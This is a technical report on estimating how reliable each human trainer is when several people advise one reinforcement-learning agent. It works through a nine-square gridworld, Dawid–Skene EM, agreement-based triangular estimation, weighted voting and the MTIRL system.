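# Estimating how reliable each trainer is when several people advise one reinforcement learner

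## What trainers tell the agent and how their errors are modelled

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. This is slow, so researchers often let people help by calling the agent's moves right or wrong, naming better moves, or picking the better of two recorded attempts. This report calls these people trainers, though papers also call them teachers, experts, annotators or workers. When several trainers advise the same agent, some are wrong more often than others, and there is usually no list of correct answers to check them against. Estimating the trainers' reliability means working out how often each one is right without such a list.

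Statisticians worked on this problem before machine-learning researchers did. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, and according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) their model became a standard tool for crowdsourcing, which collects small judgements from many people online. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, built one trainer's error rate into a reinforcement learner, but the experimenter had to supply the rate. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, had the agent estimate each trainer's reliability while it learned. They point out that the estimates are useful for more than faster learning, because a low one is a sign to whoever runs the system that either the trainer is poor or the task's reward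 does not match what the trainer is asking for.

### A world of nine squares

*Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) sets out the standard terms of reinforcement learning, and a very small world can illustrate them.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | | | goal |
| **2** | | pit | |
| **1** | | | |

The agent starts on one of the seven empty squares and can move up, down, left or right. It loses 1 point for every move. It gains 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 for falling into the pit, and either event ends the attempt. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was.

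The *state* is the agent's current situation, which in this world is just the square it stands on. An *action* is one of the four moves, and the *reward* is the number of points a move brings. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in every state. The *action value* is the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

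Here $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $V^{\pi}(s')$ is the expected total reward from the next state onwards, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The grid is small enough to give all rewards full weight ($\gamma = 1$). The *optimal action* in a state is the one with the highest action value when the agent acts as well as possible afterwards.

In square b1, in the middle of the bottom row, the optimal action is right, which leads to the goal in three moves for a total of 10 − 3 = 7. Going down bumps into the wall and wastes a move, for a total of 6. Going left is a step in the wrong direction and gives 5, and going up ends in the pit and gives −11.

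The agent starts without these numbers and must estimate them from experience. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps a table of estimated action values. After each move, it shifts that move's entry part of the way towards the reward it received plus the best estimate for the square it reached. Suppose every entry starts at zero and each shift goes half of the way. After the agent tries every move from b1 once, the entry for up is −5.5 and the entries for right, left and down are all −0.5. The agent has learned only to avoid the pit. A trainer who can see the whole grid and judges it correctly could immediately tell the agent which of the other moves is best.

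### Verdicts, recommendations and comparisons

The most common advice in this literature is a *verdict*, in which the trainer tells the agent whether its action was right or wrong. Many systems convert the verdict into a bonus or penalty and add it to the reward. Griffith and colleagues object that nobody can say how large the bonus or penalty should be, and they instead treat the verdict as a statement about whether the action was optimal. This reading is the useful one for estimating reliability because a statement can be true or false. The unobserved truth behind a verdict is binary, since the action either is or is not the best one in that state.

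People can give verdicts on actions without knowing how to solve the task themselves, as *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes; they only have to judge a result. But a trainer may judge by a different standard from the one the model assumes. If the agent bumps into the wall in b1, one trainer may say "wrong" because moving right would have been better, while another says "right" because the bump did no harm. The model counts the lenient trainer as mistaken. Late verdicts cause a similar mismatch, because a "wrong" may refer to the move before last. Griffith and colleagues leave that problem to future work and assume that each verdict concerns the action just performed.

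A trainer can also *recommend an action*. Najar and Chetouani call this a contextual instruction when it comes before the move and corrective feedback when it comes after. A recommendation is correct if it names the best of the four actions in the grid. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change that improves a stretch of behaviour, though the result need not be the best available. If the agent in b1 walks into the pit and the trainer answers "left", the answer is right as a correction (5 against −11) but wrong as a recommendation of the best action. Anyone scoring trainers therefore has to decide whether they were naming the best action or only a better one.

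The remaining kind of input is a *comparison*, in which the trainer watches two behaviours, often whole runs, and picks the better one. From b1, one run might go right and then up to the goal, for 7 points, and another might go the long way round through the left column, for 5. The correct answer is the run with the higher total reward. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes such pairwise choices as the usual form of feedback for tuning language models, where the environment gives no reward and the system has to learn one from people's answers. It adds that a true reward function may not exist for matters of taste.

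### Why there is no answer key

To check a trainer's verdict on b1, the agent would need to know that the four actions are worth 7, 6, 5 and −11, and then it would not need the trainer. Experimenters avoid this problem by simulating the trainers. Griffith and colleagues labelled by hand the optimal action in every state of two small video games, and Yamagata and colleagues ran Q-learning on their game beforehand to find the correct answers. Both groups then introduced errors into these answers at a rate they chose. This works because their grids, of 4×4 or 5×5 squares, are small enough to solve first.

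Outside such games, the correct answers are expensive or unavailable. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, worked with radiologists who judged whether a region on a scan was cancerous. Only a biopsy, which is expensive, invasive and sometimes inconclusive, could check their judgments. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, describe online workers who earn a fixed sum per answer and may answer at random when a task is too hard for them. In both settings, grading the trainers requires the correct answers, which can't be found without knowing which trainers to believe.

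### Reliability, skill and independent errors

The *latent truth* is the correct answer to a question, which nobody observes and the agent has to infer. Yamagata and colleagues represent it as a hidden variable for each pair of state and action, equal to 1 if the action is optimal in that state and 0 if not. The *reliability* of trainer $k$, written $p_k$, is the probability that the trainer's answer matches the latent truth. Griffith and colleagues call this probability consistency and write it as $C$. They assume that the trainer always knows the right answer but that noise sometimes reverses it on the way to the agent. The arithmetic is the same if the errors instead come from the trainer not knowing the answer.

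For questions with two answers, *skill* is often the handier number:

$$u_k = 2p_k - 1$$

$u_k$ is 1 for a trainer who is always right, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. If we code both the trainer's answer and the truth as +1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong", $u_k$ is the average of their product.

A small calculation shows what a known reliability is worth. Before any advice, suppose each of the four actions in b1 is equally likely to be the best, so "right is optimal" has probability 0.25. A trainer with reliability 0.8 approves the move. Bayes' rule gives

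$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.25}{0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.75} \approx 0.57$$

If the same trainer, whose reliability is 0.8, had said "wrong", the probability would have dropped from 0.25 to about 0.08. With a trainer whose reliability is 0.5, it stays at 0.25 whatever the answer. Approval from a trainer at 0.2 lowers it to 0.08, just as disapproval from the 0.8 trainer does. In simulations, Yamagata and colleagues likewise found that trainers at 0.2 and 0.8 helped the agent about equally once it had estimated their reliability. An agent that mistakes the 0.2 trainer for a 0.8 trainer raises the probability whenever it should lower it, and lowers it whenever it should raise it.

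A trainer who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right only when a question has two possible answers. If a trainer recommends one of four actions and is always wrong, each recommendation rules out only one action. A trainer who guesses among the four is right a quarter of the time. But a recommendation from a reliable trainer is more informative than a verdict on a single action. If one of the four actions is correct and all are equally likely at the start, a recommendation from a trainer who is right 80% of the time raises the probability that the named action is correct to 0.8, while an approval raises it to 0.57.

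To combine several trainers, nearly all methods rely on *conditional independence*: once the truth is fixed, one trainer's error says nothing about another's. For answers $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and truth $y$,

$$\Pr(x_1, \dots, x_M \mid y) = \prod_{k=1}^{M} \Pr(x_k \mid y)$$

If two trainers with reliabilities 0.8 and 0.7 make errors independently, they both answer a two-way question wrongly with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Their answers are still not independent, because both depend on the true answer. The trainers agree 62% of the time, with probability 0.56 that both are right and 0.06 that both are wrong.

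Real trainers easily break this assumption. Raykar and colleagues concede that it fails for their own radiologists, because an advanced cancer is so easy to see that almost all of them give it the same label. The violation does damage when trainers share mistakes. Suppose both trainers watch the grid on a screen that doesn't show the pit, so that whatever misleads the better one also misleads the other. Then they are wrong together 20% of the time, more than three times as often as the model predicts, and the agent treats their agreement as confirmation.

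### Four models of a trainer's errors

The smallest model gives each trainer a single number, the reliability $p_k$. With binary answers it is called the one-coin model, because it treats the trainer as tossing one biased coin to decide whether to answer correctly. For recommendations among four actions, Li and Yu spread the errors evenly, so each wrong action gets probability $(1-p_k)/3$. A few dozen answers per trainer can give a useful estimate of one number, which is probably why work on reinforcement learning has favoured this model. Griffith and colleagues use it for one trainer, and Yamagata and colleagues for eight. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use it for four simulated trainers with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. In all three cases, though, the simulated trainers make errors exactly as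 the model describes, so good results with them are weak evidence of how well a single number fits people.

When trainers approve or reject the agent's actions, a single number may not describe their reliability well. For example, a lenient trainer might approve 95% of optimal actions but also 40% of the others. Early in training, when the agent picks the optimal action a quarter of the time, 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.60 ≈ 69% of this trainer's verdicts are correct. Later, when the agent picks it nine times in ten, 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 ≈ 92% are correct. A single-number estimate of reliability therefore drifts upwards because the agent improved, even though the trainer hasn't changed.

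Two numbers per trainer can model the two kinds of error separately. Raykar and colleagues use the medical terms *sensitivity*, the probability that a trainer says yes when the truth is yes, and *specificity*, the probability that a trainer says no when the truth is no. One minus the sensitivity is the rate at which a trainer misses good actions, and one minus the specificity is the rate at which a trainer approves bad ones. The distinction also matters when one error does more harm than the other, as when approving a step into the pit is worse than criticizing a good move.

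When trainers recommend actions, the general model of their errors is Dawid and Skene's *confusion matrix*. It has one row for each action that might be best and one column for each action the trainer might name. Each cell holds the probability that the trainer names the column's action when the row's action is best. (Some papers swap the rows and columns.) A perfect trainer's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row sums to one, so with four actions each row has three free parameters, which makes 12 per trainer and 60 for five trainers.

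The extra numbers in a confusion matrix let the agent decode systematic mistakes. For example, a trainer who stands facing the robot might always swap left and right but get up and down correct. In the grid, up is the only best action on three squares and right is the only best action on three others, so this trainer is correct on half of those six squares. If the agent models the trainer with a single reliability of 0.5, then on hearing "left" it assigns probability one half to left and only one sixth to right. With the confusion matrix, the agent can tell that this trainer's "left" means right, so it can use every answer.

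The full matrix needs more data. Li and Yu warn that it often overfits small datasets, fitting chance patterns in the sample. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because the agent learns about an action's row only from states where that action is best. In the nine-square world left and down are never best, so six of each trainer's 12 numbers have no data behind them however long the training lasts. Li and Yu also describe a compromise with one accuracy per true action and errors spread evenly over the other actions, which takes four numbers per trainer and 20 for five. It would record that the facing trainer is bad at "right" but not what the trainer says instead.

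All of these models treat questions with the same true answer as equally hard. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, add a difficulty for each question. In their model, GLAD, trainer $k$ has an ability $a_k$, question $j$ has an easiness $b_j > 0$, and the probability of a correct answer is

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_k b_j}}$$

A trainer with ability 1.5 is right 95% of the time on an easy question ($b = 2$) and 57% of the time on a hard one ($b = 0.2$). A weaker trainer with ability 0.5 is right 73% and 52% of the time. On very hard questions, every trainer does little better than guessing. A trainer with negative ability is wrong more often than right. Modelling difficulty is useful in reinforcement learning because some questions are easier than others. Most people can see that up is a disaster in b1, but judging whether right or down is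 better takes more care.

Whitehill and colleagues tested their method, GLAD, on simulated labels from 50 labellers for 1,000 images, half of them hard. Every labeller was perfect on the easy images. On the hard ones, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and a simple majority vote 11.2%. Whitehill and colleagues report 25 good labellers for every bad one, but that ratio must be the wrong way round. With 48 good labellers, a majority vote would almost never be wrong. With 48 bad ones, it would mislabel about a fifth of the hard images, or a tenth of all images, which is close to the reported 11.2%. GLAD's result is impressive if only a couple of the labellers were good, although the simulated data had two sharply different levels of difficulty built in. On real photographs of smiles, which 20 online workers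 sorted into genuine and posed, GLAD matched the experts on 78% of images and majority vote on 72%.

GLAD as published handles only two-answer questions, so in the grid it applies to verdicts. Seven squares with four actions each make 28 possible questions, so five trainers require 5 + 28 = 33 numbers, one for each trainer and one for each question. Unlike the other totals, this one grows with the size of the world. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that nobody had established whether even unlimited answers would determine the parameters of models with item difficulty.

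| Model | Kind of advice | Numbers per trainer | Total for 5 trainers, 4 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reliability | verdict or recommendation | 1 | 5 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | verdict | 2 | 10 |
| One accuracy per true action | recommendation | 4 | 20 |
| Full confusion matrix | recommendation | 12 | 60 |
| Ability and difficulty | verdict | 1, plus 1 per question | 33 in the nine-square world |

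The totals leave out the frequencies of the true answers, which add one parameter for verdicts and three for recommendations unless the modeller fixes them in advance. For verdicts on a learning agent, sensitivity and specificity seem worth the five extra parameters, because the share of good actions is bound to change during training. The full matrix makes sense mainly when there is reason to expect trainers to swap answers systematically, for example because they see the robot from different sides.

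### What all the models take for granted

All of these models assume that each question has exactly one correct answer. In square a1, the bottom left corner, up and right are both correct, since each leads to the goal in four moves and earns 6 points. If one trainer recommends up and another recommends right, the model has to count at least one of them as wrong, even though both gave perfect advice. Griffith and colleagues found such ties in their games and removed them by giving every optimal action but one a small penalty of −10. This is easy in a simulator, but a trainer who doesn't know about the penalty will keep recommending either route, and the model will lower its estimate of their reliability. The assumption fails more seriously when trainers want different things from the agent, because then even the value of the goal is in dispute.

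The models also assume that each trainer's parameters are the same in every state. The confusion matrix lets accuracy depend on which action is best, and GLAD lets it depend on how hard the question is for everybody, but neither can represent a trainer who judges well in one part of the environment and poorly in another. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that some radiologists are better at particular kinds of lesion, and *Modeling annotator expertise* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2010) presents a model in which expertise varies with the case. In the grid, a trainer whose view of column c is blocked might judge moves from the other five empty squares with reliability 0.95 and guess, with reliability 0.5, at moves from c1 and c2. The average over the seven squares is about 0.82, and the agent will apply that figure even to the guesses, which carry no information. Yamagata and colleagues mention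 separate estimates for groups of states as a possible extension, but their method produces one average per trainer.

The last shared assumption is that a trainer's reliability stays constant over time, and fatigue is the obvious way for it to fail. Metz and colleagues list exhaustion and current knowledge among the things that shape a person's feedback. A trainer who is right 90% of the time in the first hour and guesses in the second averages 70%, which is wrong for both hours. Yamagata and colleagues partly allow for change by multiplying the weight of past estimates by 0.98 at each update, so evidence from fifty updates ago has roughly a third of its original weight. The estimate can then follow a trainer who tires or improves, but it is noisier than necessary for one whose reliability stays the same.

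## Estimating reliability from how often trainers agree

When several trainers answer the same questions, how often they agree is evidence of who is reliable, even if nobody sees the correct answers. Two trainers who are usually right will usually agree, while a trainer who guesses on two-way questions agrees with everybody about half the time. The methods below use these agreement rates to estimate each trainer's reliability.

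### Dawid and Skene's patient records

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) starts from the problem that patient records contain clinicians' errors, which often nobody can check afterwards. In its example, five anaesthetists used the same standard forms to grade the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them graded every form three times, several weeks apart, so there are 315 grades in total. *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) reanalyses these grades.

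Dawid and Skene gave each anaesthetist a confusion matrix and fitted the matrices with *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a general method for models with unobserved quantities. Here $\theta_k(a,b)$ is the probability that trainer $k$ answers $b$ when the true answer is $a$, and $\pi_a$ is the share of questions whose true answer is $a$. EM starts from a rough guess at these numbers, then alternates between two steps.

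1. *Infer each truth from the current reliabilities.* For question $j$, with answers $x_{kj}$ from the trainers who answered it, the probability that the truth is $a$ is

$$T_j(a) = \frac{\pi_a \prod_k \theta_k(a, x_{kj})}{\sum_{b} \pi_b \prod_k \theta_k(b, x_{kj})}$$

2. *Re-estimate the reliabilities from those truths.* Over the questions that trainer $k$ answered,

$$\theta_k(a,b) = \frac{\sum_{j:\,x_{kj}=b} T_j(a)}{\sum_j T_j(a)}$$

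and the new $\pi_a$ is the average of $T_j(a)$ over all questions.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Step 2 counts how often each trainer gave each answer, but because the true answers are unknown, each question counts fractionally towards every possible true answer. If each trainer has a single reliability, the new $p_k$ is the average probability, over the trainer's questions, that the trainer's answer was right.

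### Three trainers by hand

Suppose three trainers judge the same 100 moves as right or wrong. Their true reliabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, they err independently, and each move is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the counts match their expected values, all three trainers agree on 44 moves. Trainer 1 disagrees with the other two on 12, trainer 2 on 14 and trainer 3 on 30.

EM often starts from a majority vote, as *Annotator Reliability & Label Noise (II)* (2025), a university lecture, teaches it. Counting the majority as correct gives trainer 1 a score of 88 out of 100, trainer 2 a score of 86 and trainer 3 a score of 70. All but the first score are too high because every trainer's own vote helped to make the majority, and trainer 3 gains the most from this. Step 1 then uses 0.88, 0.86 and 0.70 to work out how likely the majority is to be right in each kind of case:

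| Who stands alone | Questions | Majority right, first round | Majority right, true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 44 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| trainer 1 | 12 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| trainer 2 | 14 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| trainer 3 | 30 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Step 2 gives trainer 1 credit of 0.99 on each of the 44 unanimous questions, 1 − 0.66 on each of the 12 lone stands, and so on:

$$p_1 = 0.44 \times 0.99 + 0.12 \times 0.34 + 0.14 \times 0.74 + 0.30 \times 0.95 \approx 0.86$$

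The other two come out at 0.84 and 0.63. After four rounds the estimates are 0.87, 0.83 and 0.60, so the estimate for trainer 3 is already right while the other two are still noticeably off. Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure", and each later round closes only about 3% of the remaining gap. It takes about a hundred rounds to bring trainer 1's estimate within 0.002 of 0.9.

For the anaesthetists, Pullin and colleagues fitted the same model with prior distributions on its parameters. They found that all the anaesthetists were fairly accurate and that most errors were a single grade off. The first anaesthetist gave the correct grade to about 86% of the patients whose true grade was 1. Only five patients' grades remained clearly uncertain under the model; one of these patients had a 61% probability of being grade 2 and a 39% probability of being grade 1. The model's grades for the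 other 40 were nearly certain, but that depends on the anaesthetists making independent errors, which is doubtful here. They all read the same forms, so a misleading form would mislead everyone, and the model counts one person's three readings as three separate opinions.

### A shortcut through agreement rates

With one reliability per trainer and two possible answers, there is a way to get the reliabilities without any rounds. Trainers $i$ and $j$ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

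$$A_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Substituting $p = (1+u)/2$, where $u$ is the trainer's skill, turns this into $A_{ij} = (1 + u_i u_j)/2$. Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 therefore gives the product of the two skills:

$$c_{ij} = 2A_{ij} - 1 = u_i u_j$$

With three trainers there are three such products, and one skill can be isolated:

$$\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}} = \frac{(u_1u_2)(u_1u_3)}{u_2u_3} = u_1^2$$

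In the example, trainers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the moves, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. So $c_{12} = 0.48$, $c_{13} = 0.16$ and $c_{23} = 0.12$. Then $u_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64$, so $u_1 = 0.8$ and $p_1 = 0.9$. The same calculation gives $u_2^2 = 0.36$ and $u_3^2 = 0.04$, so $p_2 = 0.8$ and $p_3 = 0.6$. All three estimates match the true reliabilities, and they were calculated only from how often each pair of trainers agreed.

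Two trainers aren't enough, because their single agreement rate of 0.74 fits reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 but also 1 and 0.74. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for three observers for this reason. Squaring also removes the sign of each skill. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, recover it by assuming that the skills add up to more than zero. Suppose trainer 3 had reliability 0.4 instead of 0.6. Then $c_{13}$ and $c_{23}$ would be −0.16 and −0.12, and the squared skill would still be 0.04, but the negative sum $u_3^2 + c_{13} + c_{23} = -0.24$ would show that trainer 3 is wrong more often than right.

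The formula does not depend on how often each verdict is correct, which is useful in reinforcement learning because the share of good moves grows as the agent improves. It does assume that each trainer is equally accurate on good and bad moves, so it fails when a trainer is lenient. When trainers recommend one of four actions and their errors are spread evenly over the other three, the same derivation works with $c_{ij} = (4A_{ij} - 1)/3$ and skill $(4p - 1)/3$.

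Bonald and Combes call their method *triangular estimation*. For each trainer it uses the pair of other trainers whose answers correlate most strongly, in either direction. An agent could run it while advice comes in, because it only has to store, for each pair of trainers, how many questions both answered and how often they agreed. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, solve the same three equations for error rates instead of skills. (Their summary of the method tells the reader to count disagreements, but the formula needs agreements.)

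### From reliabilities to votes

Once the agent has the reliabilities, it has to combine the answers. Bonald and Combes prove that the best rule, when the reliabilities are known and both answers are equally likely beforehand, is a vote in which trainer $k$ has the weight

$$w_k = \ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

A trainer's weight is the logarithm of the odds that the trainer is right. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so the weights add. A trainer who is right with probability 0.5 has weight zero. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so the agent counts that trainer's vote for the opposite answer.

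The weights in the example are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41. Trainers 2 and 3 together have a weight of only 1.79, so the weighted vote always follows trainer 1 and is right 90% of the time. A plain majority is right whenever at least two trainers are, which happens with probability 0.432 + 0.288 + 0.108 + 0.048 = 0.876. The two votes differ only when trainers 2 and 3 both disagree with trainer 1, which happens on an average of 12 questions in 100. Trainer 1 is right on 7.2 of those on average, and the other two on 4.8.

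This small gain is easy to lose by stopping EM too early. After four rounds, the weights are 1.86, 1.57 and 0.42, so trainers 2 and 3 together still narrowly outvote trainer 1, and the result is the same as a majority vote.

If one answer is more likely than the other beforehand, we add the logarithm of the prior odds to the sum. An agent that picks one of four actions at random has prior odds of 1 to 3 of choosing the best one, which adds −1.10 to the sum for approval. Trainer 1's approval then no longer outweighs two rejections, though trainer 1's rejection still outweighs two approvals. In the first case the sum, 2.20 − 1.79 − 1.10, is negative, and the probability that the move was best is one third.

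### Starting values

EM works by improving a starting guess, and some guesses lead to useless estimates. If every trainer starts at 0.5 and both answers at 50%, step 1 leaves every truth undecided, step 2 returns 0.5 for every trainer, and the estimates never change. If the three trainers start at 0.12, 0.14 and 0.30, the estimates approach 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which fit the answers exactly as well as the true values do, but with every inferred truth reversed.

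A majority vote is a sensible starting point for EM when most trainers are better than chance. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) instead use a *spectral* method, which computes the first estimates from a matrix of correlations in the answers, and then refine them with EM. They prove that the combination learns at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) had already proved convergence rates for a modified EM, more than thirty years after Dawid and Skene published the original method.

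Bonald and Combes simulated a case that violates the conditions for these guarantees. Each of 50 trainers answered a quarter of 10,000 two-way questions. Two trainers were right 95% of the time, two were wrong 95% of the time, and the other 46 were right about 51% of the time, so the group as a whole was right only slightly more often than not. A vote weighted by the trainers' true reliabilities got 18% of the questions wrong, and triangular estimation got 19% wrong. Zhang and colleagues' method got 40% wrong after ten rounds of EM, only a little better than the 47% for a majority vote. When the 46 weak trainers were right about 58% of the time, EM and the vote using true reliabilities both got 13% wrong. So EM's difficulty was in telling which of two opposite sets of answers was the true one.

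### Weak trainers and small samples

The worked example used agreement rates without any sampling noise. With 100 shared questions, the standard error of $c_{13}$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - 0.16^2}{100}} \approx 0.10$$

against a true value of 0.16. The standard error of $c_{23}$ is about the same, against a true value of only 0.12. This makes it hard to tell trainer 3 from a guesser, and it does even more harm to the estimate of trainer 1, because the formula for $u_1^2$ divides by $c_{23}$. If $c_{23}$ comes out one standard error too high, at 0.22, and the other two products are exact, trainer 1's estimated reliability drops from 0.9 to 0.8. If it comes out one standard error too low, at 0.02, $u_1^2$ is 3.84, which is impossible. About one time in eight, $c_{23}$ will be zero or negative and the formula breaks down altogether. Trainer 3's own estimate suffers less in absolute terms, because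 its formula divides by the well-measured $c_{12}$.

With a fourth trainer of reliability 0.8, the agent could estimate trainer 1 from trainers 2 and 4, whose skills have a product of 0.36, and the same one-standard-error slips would move the estimate only to about 0.86 or 0.97. Bonald and Combes prove more generally that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows as $1/(a^4\epsilon^2)$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error in skill. For each trainer, some pair of the others has the largest product of skills, ignoring signs, and $a$ is the square root of the smallest of these products. In the example, $a^4$ is 0.0144 with three trainers and 0.13 with four, so the fourth trainer cuts the number of questions needed to about a ninth.

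Joglekar and colleagues argue that nobody should dismiss a worker on a point estimate alone, since one error in 3 answers and ten errors in 30 give the same rate with very different certainty. They compute a confidence interval for each of the three agreement rates, then find the largest and smallest error rates that the ends of those intervals allow. They tested the resulting intervals on three sets of real answers, drawing 100 random trios of workers at each confidence level. On a set of 48 photo comparisons by 19 workers, and on a larger set of image-sorting tasks, the intervals contained the measured error rate at least as often as the confidence level required. On students' grading of each other's assignments, the intervals were a little too narrow at confidence levels below 70%. These results are good given that the workers' errors were correlated in all three sets, with everybody doing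 worse on the hard questions. The image-sorting result is weaker evidence because the answers treated as correct were the majority's.

Trainers with few answers cause a separate problem. A trainer who answered three questions and seems to have been right on all of them gets an estimated reliability of 1, and therefore an infinite weight that outvotes everyone else. A *prior* prevents this by mixing in imaginary answers. Pullin and colleagues' default prior is worth eight answers, 60% of them correct, so the trainer with three out of three gets (3 + 4.8)/(3 + 8) ≈ 0.71. The prior barely changes the estimate for a trainer with 90 out of 100, who gets 0.88. Because more than half of the imaginary answers are correct, the prior also pushes the fit away from the solution in which every true answer is reversed.

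There is no agreed size for the prior. The guide for Stan, a statistical programming language, suggests a prior that, with four possible answers, is equivalent to 13 imaginary answers, 10 of them correct. This would put the same newcomer at 0.81. Pullin and colleagues also describe a hierarchical model that uses the whole group's answers to estimate how trainers typically err, then pulls each trainer's matrix towards that pattern. They cite simulations and examples in which it generally predicted better than Dawid and Skene's original model, and it seems the natural choice when some trainers have answered only a few questions.

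On real data, weighting often doesn't help. Bonald and Combes compared methods on six public collections of crowd answers, after reducing the labels to two groups. The table gives the share of questions each method got wrong. EM was started with Zhang and colleagues' spectral method and run for ten rounds.

| Data set | Answers per worker (average) | Majority vote | EM | Triangular estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
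| Bird | 108 | 24% | 28% | 18% |
| Dog | 74 | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Duchenne | 19 | 28% | 30% | 26% |
| RTE | 49 | 10% | 16% | 38% |
| Temp | 61 | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Web | 88 | 14% | 6% | 3% |

The gain is large on Web, which has the most answers, but the loss on RTE is larger. Bonald and Combes got these figures after removing every worker with fewer than ten answers. Without that step, none of the methods they tried consistently matched the majority vote. An agent with four or five trainers should probably treat the plain majority vote as the baseline to beat until each trainer has answered about a hundred shared questions.

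### MTIRL: learning only from verdicts

*MTIRL* (multi-trainer interactive reinforcement learning; Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) brought the idea of estimating trainers' reliability from their agreement into reinforcement learning. Its agent gets no reward from its environment while it learns. Trainers judge whether each action was the best one, and the system merges their judgments into a single positive or negative reward that the agent learns from. Guo and colleagues describe it as the first system of this kind to combine advice from several trainers, although Yamagata and colleagues had combined simulated trainers a year earlier, for an agent that also received reward from its environment.

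The system keeps two running totals for each trainer: $g_k$, the evidence that the trainer has been right, and $h_k$, the evidence that the trainer has been wrong. From these it computes belief $b_k$, disbelief $d_k$ and uncertainty $v_k$, which add up to 1:

$$b_k = \frac{g_k}{g_k+h_k+2}, \qquad d_k = \frac{h_k}{g_k+h_k+2}, \qquad v_k = \frac{2}{g_k+h_k+2}$$

The estimated reliability is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty. The share is the rate at which a trainer would be right by chance, here one half:

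$$\hat p_k = b_k + \tfrac{1}{2} v_k = \frac{g_k+1}{g_k+h_k+2}$$

A new trainer has uncertainty 1 and an estimated reliability of 0.5. With 8 units of evidence for the trainer and 2 against, the belief is 0.67, the uncertainty 0.17 and the estimate 0.75. Guo and colleagues take these formulas from subjective logic, a theory of reasoning under uncertain trust, but the formula for the estimate is equivalent to using a prior that adds two imaginary answers to the evidence, one right and one wrong.

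For each action the system computes two probabilities that the action was the best. Call the trainers who approved it $P$ and those who rejected it $N$. The Bayesian probability, with even prior odds, is

$$B_+ = \frac{L_+}{L_+ + L_-}, \qquad L_+ = \prod_{i \in P} \hat p_i \prod_{j \in N} (1-\hat p_j), \qquad L_- = \prod_{i \in P} (1-\hat p_i) \prod_{j \in N} \hat p_j$$

The weighted vote adds the estimated reliabilities instead of multiplying them:

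$$W_+ = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} \hat p_i}{\sum_{j \in P \cup N} \hat p_j}, \qquad W_- = \frac{\sum_{i \in N} \hat p_i}{\sum_{j \in P \cup N} \hat p_j}$$

The paper has two misprints that matter when implementing the method. Equation 10, for $W_-$, repeats the numerator of equation 9, which sums over the trainers who approved. It should sum over those who rejected, as above, so that the two shares add up to 1. The paper also writes the products in $L_+$ and $L_-$ as nested, which, read literally, would count the same trainer several times.

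The final probability blends the two, using the average uncertainty $\bar v$ of the trainers who answered:

$$M_+ = (1-\bar v)\, B_+ + \bar v\, W_+$$

At the start, $\bar v$ is 1 and all trainers have equal weight, so the blend is a plain majority vote. As evidence accumulates, the Bayesian part takes over. Guo and colleagues chose this blend because the Bayesian formula is unstable while the reliability estimates are still poor. However, the vote's share falls to a tenth after only 18 units of evidence per trainer.

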